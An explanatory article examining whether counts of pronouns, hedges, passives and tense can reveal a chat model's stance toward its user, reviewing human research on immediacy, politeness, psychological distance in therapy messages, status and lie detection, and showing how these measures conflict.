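# Reading a chat model's stance toward its user from pronouns, hedges and distancing language

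## The markers, how they are counted, and what they are meant to reveal

Psychologists have long estimated how close or distant a speaker is by counting small features of wording, such as how often the speaker says "I" or "you", how many claims come with a "perhaps" or a "sort of", and how many sentences leave out the person who acts. A chat model, meaning a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers people in written conversation, produces a great many of the same words, and anyone who has its replies can easily count them. If the counts meant the same thing for a model as they are supposed to mean for a person, they would be an easy test of its stance toward the user, meaning how it is disposed to treat the person it is talking to.

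Suppose a user writes that a server has stopped responding and asks what to do. One reply is "I think you could restart it, and we can read the log together." Another is "A restart may resolve the issue; the log should then be consulted." Both give the same advice in the same order, but most readers would call the first friendly and the second stiff.

We may learn very little from that difference about the system behind the replies. The stiff reply might come from a model with a formal character, from one that is putting less into the conversation, or from one whose operator told it to write like a manual. One model could even produce both replies on two tries, because these programs normally draw each next word at random from a list of likely ones. So a description of how a reply sounds to a reader can be accurate and still be misleading about the reply's source.

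### What the words might reveal

A chat model starts out as a base model, a network that has learned to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text. A base model continues documents, so if it is given the complaint about the server, it may well go on with a second complaint from another user of the same forum. Developers then turn it into an assistant through later stages of training, called post-training, typically by showing it example conversations and rewarding replies that raters prefer. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs* (Abdou, Sahi and colleagues, 2025) describes general-purpose models in the same two steps, first broad training on varied text and then tuning to follow instructions.

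A base model learns to use "I" from text in which many people wrote about themselves. Post-training can then make the word more or less frequent for reasons unrelated to any particular conversation. When a person avoids "I", a psychologist looks for the reason in that person at that moment, but a model may avoid it because of a decision a company made months earlier.

A behavioural probe is a test that infers something about a model from its output alone. People have hoped to use wording as a probe for at least three properties, but each property needs some sign other than wording, or the test is circular. For example, if someone defines disengagement as impersonal prose, then impersonal prose detects disengagement by definition.

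A model's persona is the character it presents by default or on instruction, including its manner toward users. A pattern of choices that holds across topics would confirm the persona. Examples are whether the model points out a mistake the user hasn't noticed, and whether it gives way when the user pushes back on a correct answer. A model with a supportive persona should differ from one with a brusque persona in these choices, even after an editor has rewritten every reply in the same neutral style.

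Disengagement is reduced effort or willingness to continue. Its clearest sign is that the model ends the conversation when given a way to do so. Skipping steps, or not running tests it could have run, is weaker evidence because an observer can't easily tell inability from unwillingness.

A reply is evasive if it neither answers the question nor openly refuses to. To confirm this, a researcher checks whether the reply contains the requested information. It also helps to know whether the model gives that information when asked another way, since a model that doesn't know the answer isn't being evasive. The two replies about the server differ in nearly every marker, but neither is evasive, because the user asked what to do and both give the same two steps.

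Construct validity, an old problem in psychology, is the question of whether a score measures the property it is named after. The problem comes up below in a fairly clear form, because two schools of research use the name "distance" for counts that point in opposite directions.

### The markers

Pronouns are the simplest markers to count. "I" refers to the speaker and "you" to the person addressed. "We" is harder because English uses it for two different groups. The inclusive "we" includes the person addressed, as in "we can read the log together", while the exclusive "we" leaves that person out, as in "we have updated our terms of service". A program that counts words counts both the same way, even though the inclusive "we" draws the user in and the exclusive "we" can distance the user.

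Hedges are words or phrases that weaken a claim or the speaker's commitment to it. They are usually divided into approximators and shields, a scheme that goes back to *On hedging in physician-physician discourse* (Prince, Frader and Bosk, 1982). That paper analysed how doctors in a large paediatric intensive-care unit talked to one another, and found a great deal of uncertainty about the medicine itself as well as about the emotional and ethical side of the work. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) explains that an approximator, such as "sort of", makes the content less exact, while a shield changes only the speaker's relation to the content. Some shields signal weak commitment, as in "I think his feet were blue", and others attribute responsibility for the claim to someone else, as in "according to her estimates".

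Speakers also hedge to be accurate, to cite a source or to cooperate, so not all of these markers show retreat. "The restart takes about ten minutes" contains an approximator, but it may be the most accurate thing anyone can say about the restart. "According to the documentation" is a shield, but it is also a citation. Paige and colleagues list several reasons for hedging, including inviting a partner's input and softening criticism. In their example from a matching task, two people who couldn't see each other had to agree on names for objects. In the first round, a speaker described one object as "a car, sort of silvery purple colored". By the fifth round, it was "the purple car". The hedge had helped the partners cooperate by marking the description as provisional, and it dropped out once they had settled on a name.

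Hedges are also hard to count. "I think" is a hedge in "I think it's a little odd", but perhaps not when the speaker is answering "So what do you think?" A search for fixed strings can't tell these apart. Paige and colleagues marked the hedges by hand in 63 spoken retellings of a Road Runner cartoon, where more than a quarter of the 5,508 lines contained at least one. They then tried to automate the job. They scored each method by F1, a figure between 0 and 1 that falls when a detector misses hedges or flags false ones. BERT, a small language model that they trained on the marked lines, reached 0.908. GPT-4o, a much larger model that received only instructions and three worked examples, reached 0.712, or 0.536 without the examples. Newer models may well do better. BERT also had the advantage of learning the coders' conventions, under which "just" counted as a hedge unless it meant "only".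 What counts as a hedge varies with the kind of text, so a list made for people retelling cartoons won't necessarily suit an assistant explaining a server log.

Agentless passives are passive clauses that don't name who acts. For example, "The log should then be consulted" leaves unclear whether the user, the model or someone else should read the log. The construction is an attractive marker of distance because it leaves out both speaker and addressee. But it is also ordinary technical style, and a word list can't find it reliably because the passive depends on grammar, not on any single word.

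Tense and abstraction are less direct markers. A speaker can present an event as happening now, in the past or in the future, and researchers in several traditions read the present tense as closer. But tense also indicates when things happened, as in "The server crashed at noon", which is in the past tense because noon has passed.

The standard scale for abstraction comes from Semin and Fiedler's *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons* (1988), which sorts the words people use about one another into four levels. From most concrete to most abstract, these are verbs that describe an action, verbs that interpret an action, verbs for states, and adjectives. A reply to the user with the broken server could use any of the four: "you typed the old password", "you mishandled the login", "you distrust the new system", or "you are careless". Semin and Fiedler found that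 the more abstract the wording, the more lasting the quality seems and the more the sentence tells about its subject. Abstract wording therefore moves away from the particular event but not necessarily from the person, and "you are careless" is uncomfortably personal even though it is at the most abstract level.

### Two accounts of impersonal wording

*Language within language* (Wiener and Mehrabian, 1968) gives the plainest theory of why these markers might reflect how a speaker regards a listener. It uses "immediacy" to mean how directly wording links a speaker to the listener or the topic, and "non-immediacy" to mean the opposite. According to the theory, people approach what they like and avoid what they don't, in their wording as well as in their physical movements.

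Bradac, Bowers and Courtright, in *Three Language Variables in Communication Research* (1979), illustrate the idea with five sentences about a party, each less immediate than the one before. The first begins "We certainly will enjoy". The second splits the pronoun into "You and I". The third puts "I think" in front and weakens "will" to "may". In the fourth, what the pair may enjoy has shrunk to the food, and "the party" has become "that party". By the fifth the speaker is telling the listener "you must enjoy the beef Wellington", with the speaker trailing behind in a final "with me". Each change loosens a tie between the speaker and the speaker's own feelings, the listener or the event. Bradac and colleagues name the dimensions along which such changes run:

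- tense, with the present more immediate than the past
- "the" as against "that"
- whether a person or thing comes early or late in a sequence
- willingness as against obligation ("want" and "must")
- mutuality ("Dave and I do X" as against "I do X with Dave")
- probability ("will" and "may")

In this theory, low immediacy is a sign of low liking, but Bradac and colleagues also connect it with stress. Even a human speaker may therefore use distancing language because of stress rather than dislike for the listener.

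Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson attributed impersonal wording to a quite different motive, politeness. Their theory, best known in its 1987 version, starts from face, the public self-image that people want to keep up and want others to respect. Positive face is a person's want that "his wants be desirable to at least some others" (quoted in eLanguages' *social interaction and face*), or roughly the wish to be liked and to belong. Negative face is the wish to act without interference. Advice and requests threaten negative face because they press the listener to do something, and speakers have ways of softening that pressure.

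Some softeners take the people out of the sentence. Speakers replace "I" and "you" with indefinite words, switch to the passive, shift the tense, turn verbs into nouns, or state a request as a general rule. The stiff reply about the server does several of these at once. "A restart may resolve the issue" uses "restart" as a noun and contains no command. Wiener and Mehrabian interpret this as speakers distancing themselves, while for Brown and Levinson the speaker may be taking care not to boss anyone about.

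The friendly reply is also polite. "We can read the log together" appeals to positive face by treating the job as shared, and "I think you could" looks after negative face by leaving the decision with the user. "I think" could therefore be weakening the speaker's commitment to the claim or protecting the listener's freedom, and the text alone doesn't settle which. A chat model might also use the phrase without anything inside it that corresponds to either motive, because it has learned to reproduce polite forms from a vast amount of human writing.

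### From words to a score

The standard tool for counting these markers is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that reports what share of a text's words fall into set categories. The friendly reply has thirteen words, one of which is "I", so its rate of first-person singular pronouns is one in thirteen, or 7.7%. Because LIWC only matches words against lists, it is fast and gives the same result every time on the same text, but it misses context, including sentence structure and who is writing to whom. Abdou and colleagues point out that counts of pronouns and tenses miss more abstract forms of distancing, such as conditional and counterfactual statements ("if this had happened to a friend...").

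Nook, Hull and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic measures of psychological distance track symptom levels and treatment outcomes*, turned LIWC's counts into a distance score. Their texts were messages that clients sent to therapists on Talkspace, an online therapy service, and they compared the scores with the clients' symptoms of anxiety and depression. They defined two proportions and a mean:

Social distance = (second person + first-person plural + third person) / all personal pronouns

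Temporal distance = (past + future) / (past + future + present)

Composite = (social distance + temporal distance) / 2

Each score runs from 0 to 1. Social distance is the share of personal pronouns other than "I", "me" and the like. Temporal distance is the share of verbs not in the present tense.

Nook and colleagues began with an older measure but dropped it because its scores were affected by how many pronouns and verbs clients used overall. Both increased over the course of treatment, presumably because the topics changed. Using a proportion removes this effect, since a message with twice as many pronouns in the same mix gets the same score.

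The social score of the friendly reply is easy to work out by hand. "I think you could restart it, and we can read the log together" contains four pronouns: "I", "you", "it" and "we". The formula covers personal pronouns only, so the impersonal "it" drops out. Of the three that remain, "you" and "we" are not first-person singular:

Social distance = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3

In the Talkspace data, the average client message had 8.13 first-person singular pronouns and 3.75 others. Dividing the average number of others by the average total gives a score of about 0.32. By this measure, the friendly reply, with its "we" and "together", is about twice as distant as the messages of people in therapy.

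The reply "A restart may resolve the issue; the log should then be consulted" has no personal pronouns, so its social score is 0/0, which is undefined. Its temporal score is 0 if its verbs are counted as present tense, but the composite needs both scores, so it is undefined too. The formula therefore rates the warm reply as distant and gives no score for this cold one.

Nook and colleagues had the same problem and treated such messages as missing. In the larger of their two datasets, 9.4% of client messages had no pronouns and 7.1% had no verbs, which left 11.2% unusable for the composite. That loss is tolerable for people writing to their therapists, but it could ruin the result for a chat model, because the replies without pronouns are the impersonal ones that a test for distance is supposed to detect. Dropping them means judging the model only by its more personal replies, so a model that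 wrote ninety manual-style replies and ten chatty ones would be scored on the ten.

Plain rates avoid this problem. "You" and "we" make up two of the thirteen words in the friendly reply, or 15.4%, and none of the twelve in the stiff one. These rates can always be calculated, and they rank the two replies as a reader would. But they bring back the drift that Nook and colleagues were trying to remove, because a conversation about the user's divorce will contain more "you" than one about a sorting algorithm, whatever the model's manner.

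The choice of denominator also needs care. Abdou and colleagues, who reuse the formula, shorten its denominator to "total pronouns". *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (2024), which applies the same composite to short pieces that people wrote about themselves, also refers to all pronouns. Someone who took this wording literally would count "it", and the friendly reply's score would fall from 2/3 to 2/4.

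### Distance from whom?

The friendly reply gets an odd result because the formula measures distance from oneself. In *Linguistic Distancing and Emotion Regulation*, Nook explains that people can calm a painful feeling by thinking of the situation as removed from themselves, which is called self-distancing. They can use language to do this, for instance by dropping "I" or the present tense. A client who moves from "I always ruin everything" to "people make mistakes" has stepped back from the distress. For this purpose, "you", "we" and "they" all work equally well as replacements for "I", because none of them is "I".

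The relevant measure of how a model treats its user is instead addressee distance, the use of wording that separates the speaker from the person addressed, such as avoiding "you" and "we". This measure depends on which words replace those pronouns. A few invented replies show how much the two measures can differ.

| Reply | Social distance (from oneself) | "You" and "we" per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
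| "I restarted it and I read the log" | 0 | 0 |
| "They restarted it and they read the log" | 1 | 0 |
| "You restarted it and you read the log" | 1 | 25 |
| "I think you could restart it, and we can read the log together" | 2/3 | 15.4 |
| "A restart may resolve the issue; the log should then be consulted" | undefined | 0 |

The second and third replies both get the highest possible social score, though one is about absent strangers and the other is only about the user. The right-hand column, which shows the rate of "you", distinguishes them. But a high rate can mean attention or accusation, since "you broke it" would also score very high.

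The party sentences show the conflict even more clearly, because Bradac and colleagues themselves ranked them by immediacy. The most immediate sentence has a single pronoun, "we", so its social distance is 1, the maximum. "You and I" scores 1/2. Each of the remaining three has two first-person singular pronouns and one "you", and scores 1/3. The distance score therefore falls over the first three sentences as immediacy decreases, then stays the same. A researcher who used the score to measure closeness to the listener would get the order backwards.

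Much of the disagreement between the two traditions comes from "you" and "we", but some comes from "I think". In the party sentences, "I think" adds distance because it presents the event as the speaker's opinion, whereas the social score counts its "I" as closeness. Removing it from the friendly reply leaves "You could restart it, and we can read the log together", which raises the social distance from 2/3 to 1 but makes the reply more direct on the immediacy account. Both traditions treat the present tense as close.

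A single sentence is an unfair test, because one message reveals very little. Nook and colleagues averaged the scores of all the messages a client had sent over about three weeks, and a fair study of a model would also need many replies. But averaging only removes noise. If "you" counts toward distance in every message, it will count toward distance in the mean.

Abdou and colleagues ran into a related problem when they turned from the clients' messages to the therapists'. A therapist may write from a distance or may encourage the client to take one ("how might this look to you in a year?"). The researchers scored these separately, using an LLM judge (a language model instructed to rate text) instead of a word list. A chat model's position is more like the therapist's than the client's. Therapists and chat models both write mostly about somebody else's problem, so "you" will be common in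 their messages however they feel about the person, if they feel anything.

"Immediacy" is as ambiguous a label as "distance". Höhn (2024), in *Non-Referential Functions of Language in Social Agents*, takes the word from a different line of work, by the linguists Peter Koch and Wulf Oesterreicher, who use "language of immediacy" roughly for informal talk and "language of distance" for formal writing. In this sense, the markers of immediacy are contractions, slang, unfinished sentences and pet names. Höhn had ChatGPT play a ninety-year-old fisherman at his birthday party and found that it showed closeness almost only through terms such as "my little buddy". Höhn reports finding no contractions, but the sample reply in the paper contains "I'm" and "could've", which suggests that hand-coding has its own errors. By this standard, the stiff reply about the server is distant because it is bookish,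 and it would still be distant if it said "you" in every clause.

Researchers therefore need to specify which kind of distance they are measuring before they count any words. A model's stance toward its user is a matter of addressee distance, which they can measure by counting "you" and inclusive "we". They need to remove exclusive uses of "we", by hand or with a judge, and keep replies that contain neither marker in the sample as zeros. The social score suits text in which a speaker describes its own situation. If a researcher applies it to ordinary advice, a finding that the model "distanced itself" may reflect only its frequent use of "you".

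## What the markers show when the speaker is human

Anyone who infers a chat model's attitude from its pronouns is relying on studies of people. If pronoun counts reveal little about people's attitudes, there isn't much reason to trust them for a model. The human studies have found real effects, but most are small, and a change in how often someone uses a word can mean opposite things depending on who is writing and why.

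### Liking

The claim most relevant to a model's stance toward its user is that people write more directly to those they like. Albert Mehrabian and Morton Wiener tested this in 1966 by asking people to imagine writing to somebody they liked in one condition and somebody they disliked in the other. According to Bradac and colleagues, the messages to the liked person were more immediate, as the theory predicted, and four other experiments from 1967 to 1974 support the same conclusion.

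The experimenters assigned each writer an attitude, so the attitude must have produced the difference in wording. But the writers only imagined the attitude. Most people know what a letter to a disliked acquaintance sounds like and can write one without disliking anybody. The experiment therefore can't separate wording caused by a feeling from wording that a competent writer picks to fit the relationship. This may not matter much for an ordinary letter-writer, since the feeling and the choice usually go together, but it matters a great deal for a system that learned to write by predicting text.

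Mehrabian also studied how readers infer attitude from wording. In several experiments from 1966 and 1967, readers took more immediate wording as a sign of more positive feeling. Bradac and colleagues conclude that readers perceive the link accurately. A more cautious conclusion is that writers and readers share an expectation about how liking sounds. To show accuracy, one would want to test whether readers can tell genuine letters between friends from genuine letters between enemies.

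It is also unclear whether the liking is for a message's topic or its recipient. Bradac and colleagues state their generalisation in terms of the topic, but the experiment they describe varied liking for the recipient. A writer's attitudes to the two can differ. For example, a doctor may write coolly about a tumour to a patient she is very fond of, and a count of the whole letter will mix the two attitudes.

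Stress can also lower immediacy, whatever the writer feels about the reader. In a 1962 study by Greenberg and Tannenbaum, journalism students who believed that administrators were threatening their programme used fewer first-person pronouns than others who wrote on the same topic without that belief. In 1975, Conville found an almost perfect inverse relationship between people's anxiety scores and their immediacy. A year later, Hart found that Richard Nixon's language was less immediate on occasions that were uncomfortable for him.

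Bradac and colleagues couldn't say how strong the effect of liking is, because researchers had not agreed on how to measure immediacy. One researcher's "high" level might fall within another's "low" range. Most studies also compared only two levels, which would make a curved relationship look like a straight line. A few studies of related features of wording found that the effects of these features on listeners could reverse when the speaker's sex or status changed. A fair number of experiments therefore support the theory behind the markers of closeness, but they give no dependable figure for the size of the effect, which is what someone who wants to use the markers as a test needs most.

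### Distress

Research on self-distancing has larger samples and reports effect sizes. Nook, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion Regulation is Associated with Increases in Linguistic Measures*, reanalysed data from an experiment that some of the same researchers had reported in 2017. Online, 217 adults in the United States each viewed 60 images. They just looked at the neutral images and some of the unpleasant ones, and tried to reinterpret the other unpleasant ones to feel less bad. For each image, they typed their thoughts for 30 seconds and then rated how bad they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants felt less bad when they reinterpreted unpleasant images than when they just looked at them.

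The researchers scored the typed thoughts for distance on five LIWC categories. First-person singular pronouns, present-tense verbs and words such as "would" and "could" counted as close, while articles and words of more than six letters counted as distant. The five categories did not vary together closely. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the parts of a score rise and fall together, was only .52, and researchers usually want at least .7. The scoring also conflicts with the immediacy tradition, which treats "may" in place of "will" as a step away from the listener. In a reply that begins "I think you could restart it", the word "could" counts as close in the LIWC score, but its tentativeness would count as distant in the immediacy tradition.

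People whose typed thoughts were more distant also wrote more abstractly. The standardised coefficient was 0.58, so a person one standard deviation higher on distance was, on average, a little over half a standard deviation higher on abstraction. To rule out that the two scores were based on the same words, Nook and colleagues wrote a short passage about a frightening spider ("I am scared and I hate that the spider is so huge") and a second version with "he" for "I" and the past tense for the present. Both versions got the same abstractness score, 2.8125, although their distance scores would be very different, so the correlation doesn't come from overlap between the two measures. The example also shows that an editor can easily change a distance score without any change in how the writer feels.

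There is some evidence that distancing language reduces distress. In an experiment by Ethan Kross and colleagues, people who prepared for a stressful speech by addressing themselves as "you" or by name felt less distress and performed better than people who used "I". Nook (2023), in *The Promise of Affective Language for Identifying and Intervening on Psychopathology*, reports that in several laboratory studies, how far people's language shifted toward distancing predicted how well they had calmed themselves. But he lists as open questions whether distancing one's language reduces symptoms, whether a third factor explains the link, and whether the link exists in other languages and cultures. Most of the research used English speakers in Western countries.

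The therapy messages from Talkspace are the best test of whether any of this holds outside the laboratory. The earlier study of them used word counts, but Abdou and colleagues had a language model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, rate the messages of 3,727 of the clients. They gave it a definition of psychological distance and asked it to rate each message at one of five levels. So that the same message would always get the same score, they averaged the five levels, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. As in the earlier study, they compared each client's average score over about three weeks with questionnaires on depression and anxiety.

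| Relationship in the clients' messages | Standardised coefficient | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Distance rises over the course of treatment | 0.09 | 0.4% |
| A client has fewer symptoms in periods when their own language is more distant than usual | −0.06 | 1.5% |
| Clients whose language is more distant than other clients' have fewer symptoms | −0.21 | 3.0% |

With several hundred thousand messages, all three relationships are clearly distinguishable from chance, but they are tiny. Even the strongest explains only 3% of the variance in symptoms, so a therapist would learn next to nothing from a new client's distance score about how that client was doing. The relationships were weaker still when measured with word counts, significantly so for two of the three.

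The language model and the word count often gave different scores, which correlated at 0.51 and so shared about a quarter of their variance. Abdou and colleagues looked at the messages where the two scores differed most, and published paraphrases to protect the clients. One client wrote "We had a fantastic time at a concert tonight!" The word count gave this the highest possible distance because it contains no "I" and is in the past tense, while the language model gave it a low one. Another client described feeling like an onlooker to their own life, and the word count gave that message no distance because it was full of "I" and the present tense. The language model's score seems plainly right for both messages.

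The LLM judge's distance scores may partly reflect mood, because they fell as the number of emotional words rose. The questionnaires ask about low mood and worry, so a rating that picked up mood would track symptoms better without measuring distance any better. Nobody checked the ratings against human ones. A smaller version of the same model, with 8 billion parameters, gave inconsistent results, so the choice of LLM judge also matters.

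Findings from the two traditions appear to conflict on "I". The journalism students used it less when they felt threatened, but the Talkspace clients' language became more distant as their symptoms eased, on a measure that depends heavily on using "I" less. Both findings could well be true, because the students were writing about a public dispute, in which worried people may prefer to avoid drawing attention to themselves, while the clients were writing about their own suffering. A falling rate of "I" would then be a sign of strain in one kind of text and of recovery in the other.

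### Writing in a professional role

The therapists are the closest human parallel to an assistant in these data. Both write mostly about somebody else's problem, and both carry their manner from one client or user to the next. A therapist's manner comes largely from training and professional norms, so one who rarely writes "I" may have been taught not to talk about herself.

Abdou and colleagues had 273,208 messages from 1,359 therapists. The language model rated the therapists' own distance with the same instructions as for clients, and used separate instructions to rate how much they encouraged clients to step back. The therapists' own distance had no detectable relationship with clients' symptoms (coefficients of 0.006 between periods with the same client and −0.016 between different pairs of client and therapist). But in periods when a therapist encouraged stepping back more than usual,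 that client had fewer symptoms (−0.16). This explained 8.9% of the variance and was the strongest link with symptoms in the study.

The measure weakly tracked clients' symptoms in the clients' own writing, but not in the therapists' writing. The therapists' wording may still reflect how the therapists themselves felt. The researchers compared it with how the clients felt, and didn't ask the therapists whether they were tired, bored or fond of the person they were writing to. But the result suggests that in a helper's messages, it is more useful to look at what the helper is trying to get the other person to do than at how personal the sentences are.

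One of the paraphrased messages also shows that an LLM judge is limited to measuring the kind of distance its instructions define. A therapist writes, "That's wonderful, and he took it well," and adds that the man probably felt grateful for the client's trust. Most readers would call this warm, but the model rated it as highly distanced, presumably because it was instructed to rate distance from oneself and the therapist isn't talking about herself.

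### Rank

Pronoun use also varies with status. In all five studies in *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies* (2014), by Kacewicz, Pennebaker and colleagues, people of higher status used "I" less and "we" and "you" more. In the first study, groups of four worked on a decision with a randomly chosen leader. In the next two, pairs either worked on a task or chatted to get to know each other. The fourth used the email of nine people who reported their status relative to each correspondent, and the fifth used 40 letters by soldiers in Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

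Some of these samples are very small, but the agreement across such different settings is fairly convincing. The random choice of leaders is especially useful because it shows that position in the group was enough to change how people wrote, and that the difference didn't arise because confident people tend to end up in charge. The researchers' explanation is that people of lower rank pay more attention to themselves, and people of higher rank to others.

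People in charge thus tend to say "I" rarely and "you" and "we" often. Advisers probably do too, even when they are plainly subordinate, as when a junior technician tells the head of a company how to reset a password.

### Lying

The idea that liars avoid "I" owes much of its popularity to *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003). The researchers ran LIWC on five sets of true and false accounts: three about attitudes to abortion, one about feelings toward friends, and one in which speakers denied a mock theft. Liars referred less to themselves and to other people, used more negative emotion words, and told simpler stories, with fewer words such as "but" and "except". The researchers suggested that liars prefer not to own what they are saying and that inventing a story takes mental effort. A program using the word counts classified 61% of the accounts correctly, or 67% when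 the topic stayed the same, compared with 50% for guessing.

Many studies followed. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, pooled 44 of them, with 3,780 speakers and writers and 79 cues that computer programs had counted. Her effect sizes give the difference between true and false accounts in standard deviations. A positive number means that the cue is more common in true accounts, and by the usual convention 0.2 is already small. The cues that matter here are these:

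| Cue | Effect size in Hauch | 95% interval | More common in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person singular ("I") | −0.06 | −0.13 to 0.00 | neither |
| First-person plural ("we") | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 | neither |
| All first-person pronouns | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.22 | true accounts |
| Second-person pronouns | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.02 | false accounts |
| Third-person pronouns | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | false accounts |
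| Passive verbs | 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.18 | neither |
| Present tense | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 | neither |
| Tentative words ("perhaps") | 0.13 | 0.06 to 0.20 | true accounts |
| Modal verbs ("could") | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.06 | neither |

Hauch concludes that liars distance themselves from events, based on a group of cues rather than a distancing score computed for each account. As predicted, liars used fewer first-person pronouns in total and more second-person and third-person pronouns. Passives, tenses and generalising terms showed no reliable difference. The third-person result contradicts Newman and colleagues, who found that liars referred to other people less.

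"I" and "we" show no effect separately but do show one when combined, partly because the three figures come from different sets of accounts. The figure for "I" covers 3,761 accounts and the figure for all first-person pronouns covers only 2,541, because studies differed in which categories they reported. The combined figure also leaves out one extreme result in the opposite direction, from a study of children.

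The average for "I" combines opposite effects that cancel out. Liars used "I" less than truth-tellers in stories about something unpleasant (0.27) and more in stories about something neutral (−0.25). They also used it less in conversation with another person (0.34) and more when they wrote or spoke without any interaction (−0.22). Hauch suggests that someone lying about a misdeed has a reason to spread the blame by saying "we" instead of "I", which someone lying about a harmless topic lacks. She also cites a study in which North African participants used first-person pronouns most when lying, while white British participants used them most when telling the truth. To interpret a low rate of "I", a reader therefore has to know the situation well enough to tell which way the effect runs. Only two of the data sets on "I" came from conversations by computer, the setting most like a chat with a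 model, and these showed no difference (−0.04).

Even where the direction is known, the effects are too small to say much about one account. Suppose that the rates of a cue follow bell curves of equal width among liars and truth-tellers, and that half the accounts are lies. The best single cut-off then sorts this share of accounts correctly:

Share correct = Φ(d / 2)

Here d is the effect size and Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For all first-person pronouns, d is 0.14 and the share is 53%. Combining cues helps only a little. If the three pronoun cues that worked were independent of one another, together they would be worth

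d = √(0.14² + 0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.20

and would sort 54% correctly. In practice they overlap, since someone who talks less about themselves usually talks more about others, so the true figure is probably lower. As it happens, 54% is also how often people are right when they simply guess who is lying, according to two earlier meta-analyses that Hauch cites.

This resolves most of an apparent disagreement in the literature. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, report that self-references have no relationship with deception, which sounds like the opposite of Hauch's conclusion. But the effect sizes they dismiss run from −0.18 to 0.14, and their numbers match Hauch's so closely that both are probably describing the same meta-analysis. Hauch calls 0.14 a small but reliable effect and Vrij and colleagues treat it as no effect. For a theory of lying Hauch's description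 may be the more useful one, and for a test of individual speakers the other is nearer the mark. (On words such as "but" and "except", Vrij and colleagues report that liars use more of them, where Hauch found fewer. They seem to have misread a sign, because in the sentence before it they treat a negative number as meaning "more common in lies" and here they treat a positive one that way.)

Hedges were a worse sign of lying than pronouns, because tentative words were slightly more common in true accounts. Hauch suggests that liars avoid sounding unsure because they want to be believed, whereas honest people are readier to admit that they don't quite remember. An earlier meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues found that liars seem more uncertain to observers (an effect of 0.30). Both results can be right if the impression comes from voice or manner rather than words. In that case, a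 program that treated words like "perhaps" as signs of lying would be slightly more likely to flag true accounts than false ones.

Vrij and colleagues argue for judging clusters of cues rather than single ones, and clusters do perform better. In one method, trained raters score a statement on 19 criteria, such as how much detail it contains and whether the speaker corrects himself without prompting. The total score separates true from false statements by 0.55 standard deviations in adults and 0.78 in children, more than any single criterion does. Adding up weak word counts, such as pronoun counts, wouldn't be equivalent, because the 19 criteria are better cues and raters have to judge them from the meaning of the whole statement.

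Police forces and secret services are more likely to use a different method called Scientific Content Analysis, which does treat pronouns such as "I" and "we" as a sign of truthfulness. Its supporters often cite a field study of criminal suspects that reported an accuracy of about 85%. Vrij and colleagues point out that in most of those cases nobody knew whether the suspect was lying, so the figure can't show that the method detects lies. Laboratory experiments in which the researchers did know have found no evidence that it works, even though experienced professionals have used it for years.

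In the most sceptical recent study, *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger suspected that programs that seemed to detect lies had instead learned quirks of how each collection of texts was put together. In many collections, for instance, the true hotel reviews come from a website and the false ones from paid volunteers. So the researchers asked people to argue in writing, in German or English, for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. They counted an argument as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the statement. In later rounds they asked about the belief before and after writing, because people can persuade themselves as they write.

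The usual cues each had at most a negligible correlation with deception in these texts, and every kind of detector tested, including large language models, performed close to chance. Some older English collections showed significant correlations, but these were weak, and the cues that worked in one collection didn't work in the next.

The result of Velutharambath and colleagues doesn't prove that lying never shows in a text. Their writers had nothing at stake, and an argument about a factual statement may leave little room for "I" whether or not the writer is sincere. In Hauch's data, too, liars who talked about their attitudes dropped first-person pronouns more than other liars did (0.31). But much of what people ask of a chat model is arguments and explanations about matters of fact, and the human evidence for these cues is weakest in that kind of writing.

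A more dependable sign of lying is saying less. In Hauch's data, liars used fewer words than truth-tellers, and word count separated the two groups better than any pronoun (0.24). Liars may say less on purpose. Vrij and colleagues describe an experiment in which everyone carried out the same mission and some participants had to lie about its purpose. The interviewer never asked about the purpose, so the liars could have described everything they did truthfully, but they still gave fewer details than the truth-tellers.

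### Evasion

Withholding something differs from lying, and researchers have mostly studied it without counting words. In *Equivocal Communication* (1990), Janet Beavin Bavelas and colleagues attribute vague or sidestepping answers to the speaker's situation. They argue that people equivocate when they have to answer but every direct answer would have bad consequences. Suppose a friend gives you a hideous vase and asks whether you like it. "No" would hurt the friend, "yes" would be a lie, and silence would be as bad as "no".

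The researchers tested this by giving people scenarios of this kind, along with versions in which a direct answer did no harm, such as one where the person likes the gift. People answered clearly in the harmless versions and equivocated in the others, so their evasiveness depended on the question. When the choice was between a hurtful truth and a kind lie, people tended to avoid both and say something true that didn't quite answer the question.

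Judges then rated each reply on four scales: how clear it was, how far it gave the speaker's own opinion, how far it was addressed to the person who asked, and how directly it answered the question. The second and third are close to self-distancing and addressee distance. The fourth is evasiveness itself, and Bavelas and colleagues had good reason to rate it separately, because a reply can have every marker of closeness and still be evasive. "You're so thoughtful!" is in the present tense, addresses the friend directly and has no hedge, but it doesn't tell the friend whether you like the vase. A reply can also be full of hedges and still answer the question, as in "I think I might prefer the blue one, perhaps."

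Peter Bull took the same approach to politicians, whom the public tends to regard as evasive by nature. In *How Not to Answer Questions in Political Interviews* (1993), he and Kate Mayer checked whether each reply in television interviews from the 1987 British general election gave the information requested. Margaret Thatcher failed to reply to 56% of the questions and Neil Kinnock to 59%. The two rivals had very different policies and styles, so their similar rates are easier to explain by the interviews than by their characters.

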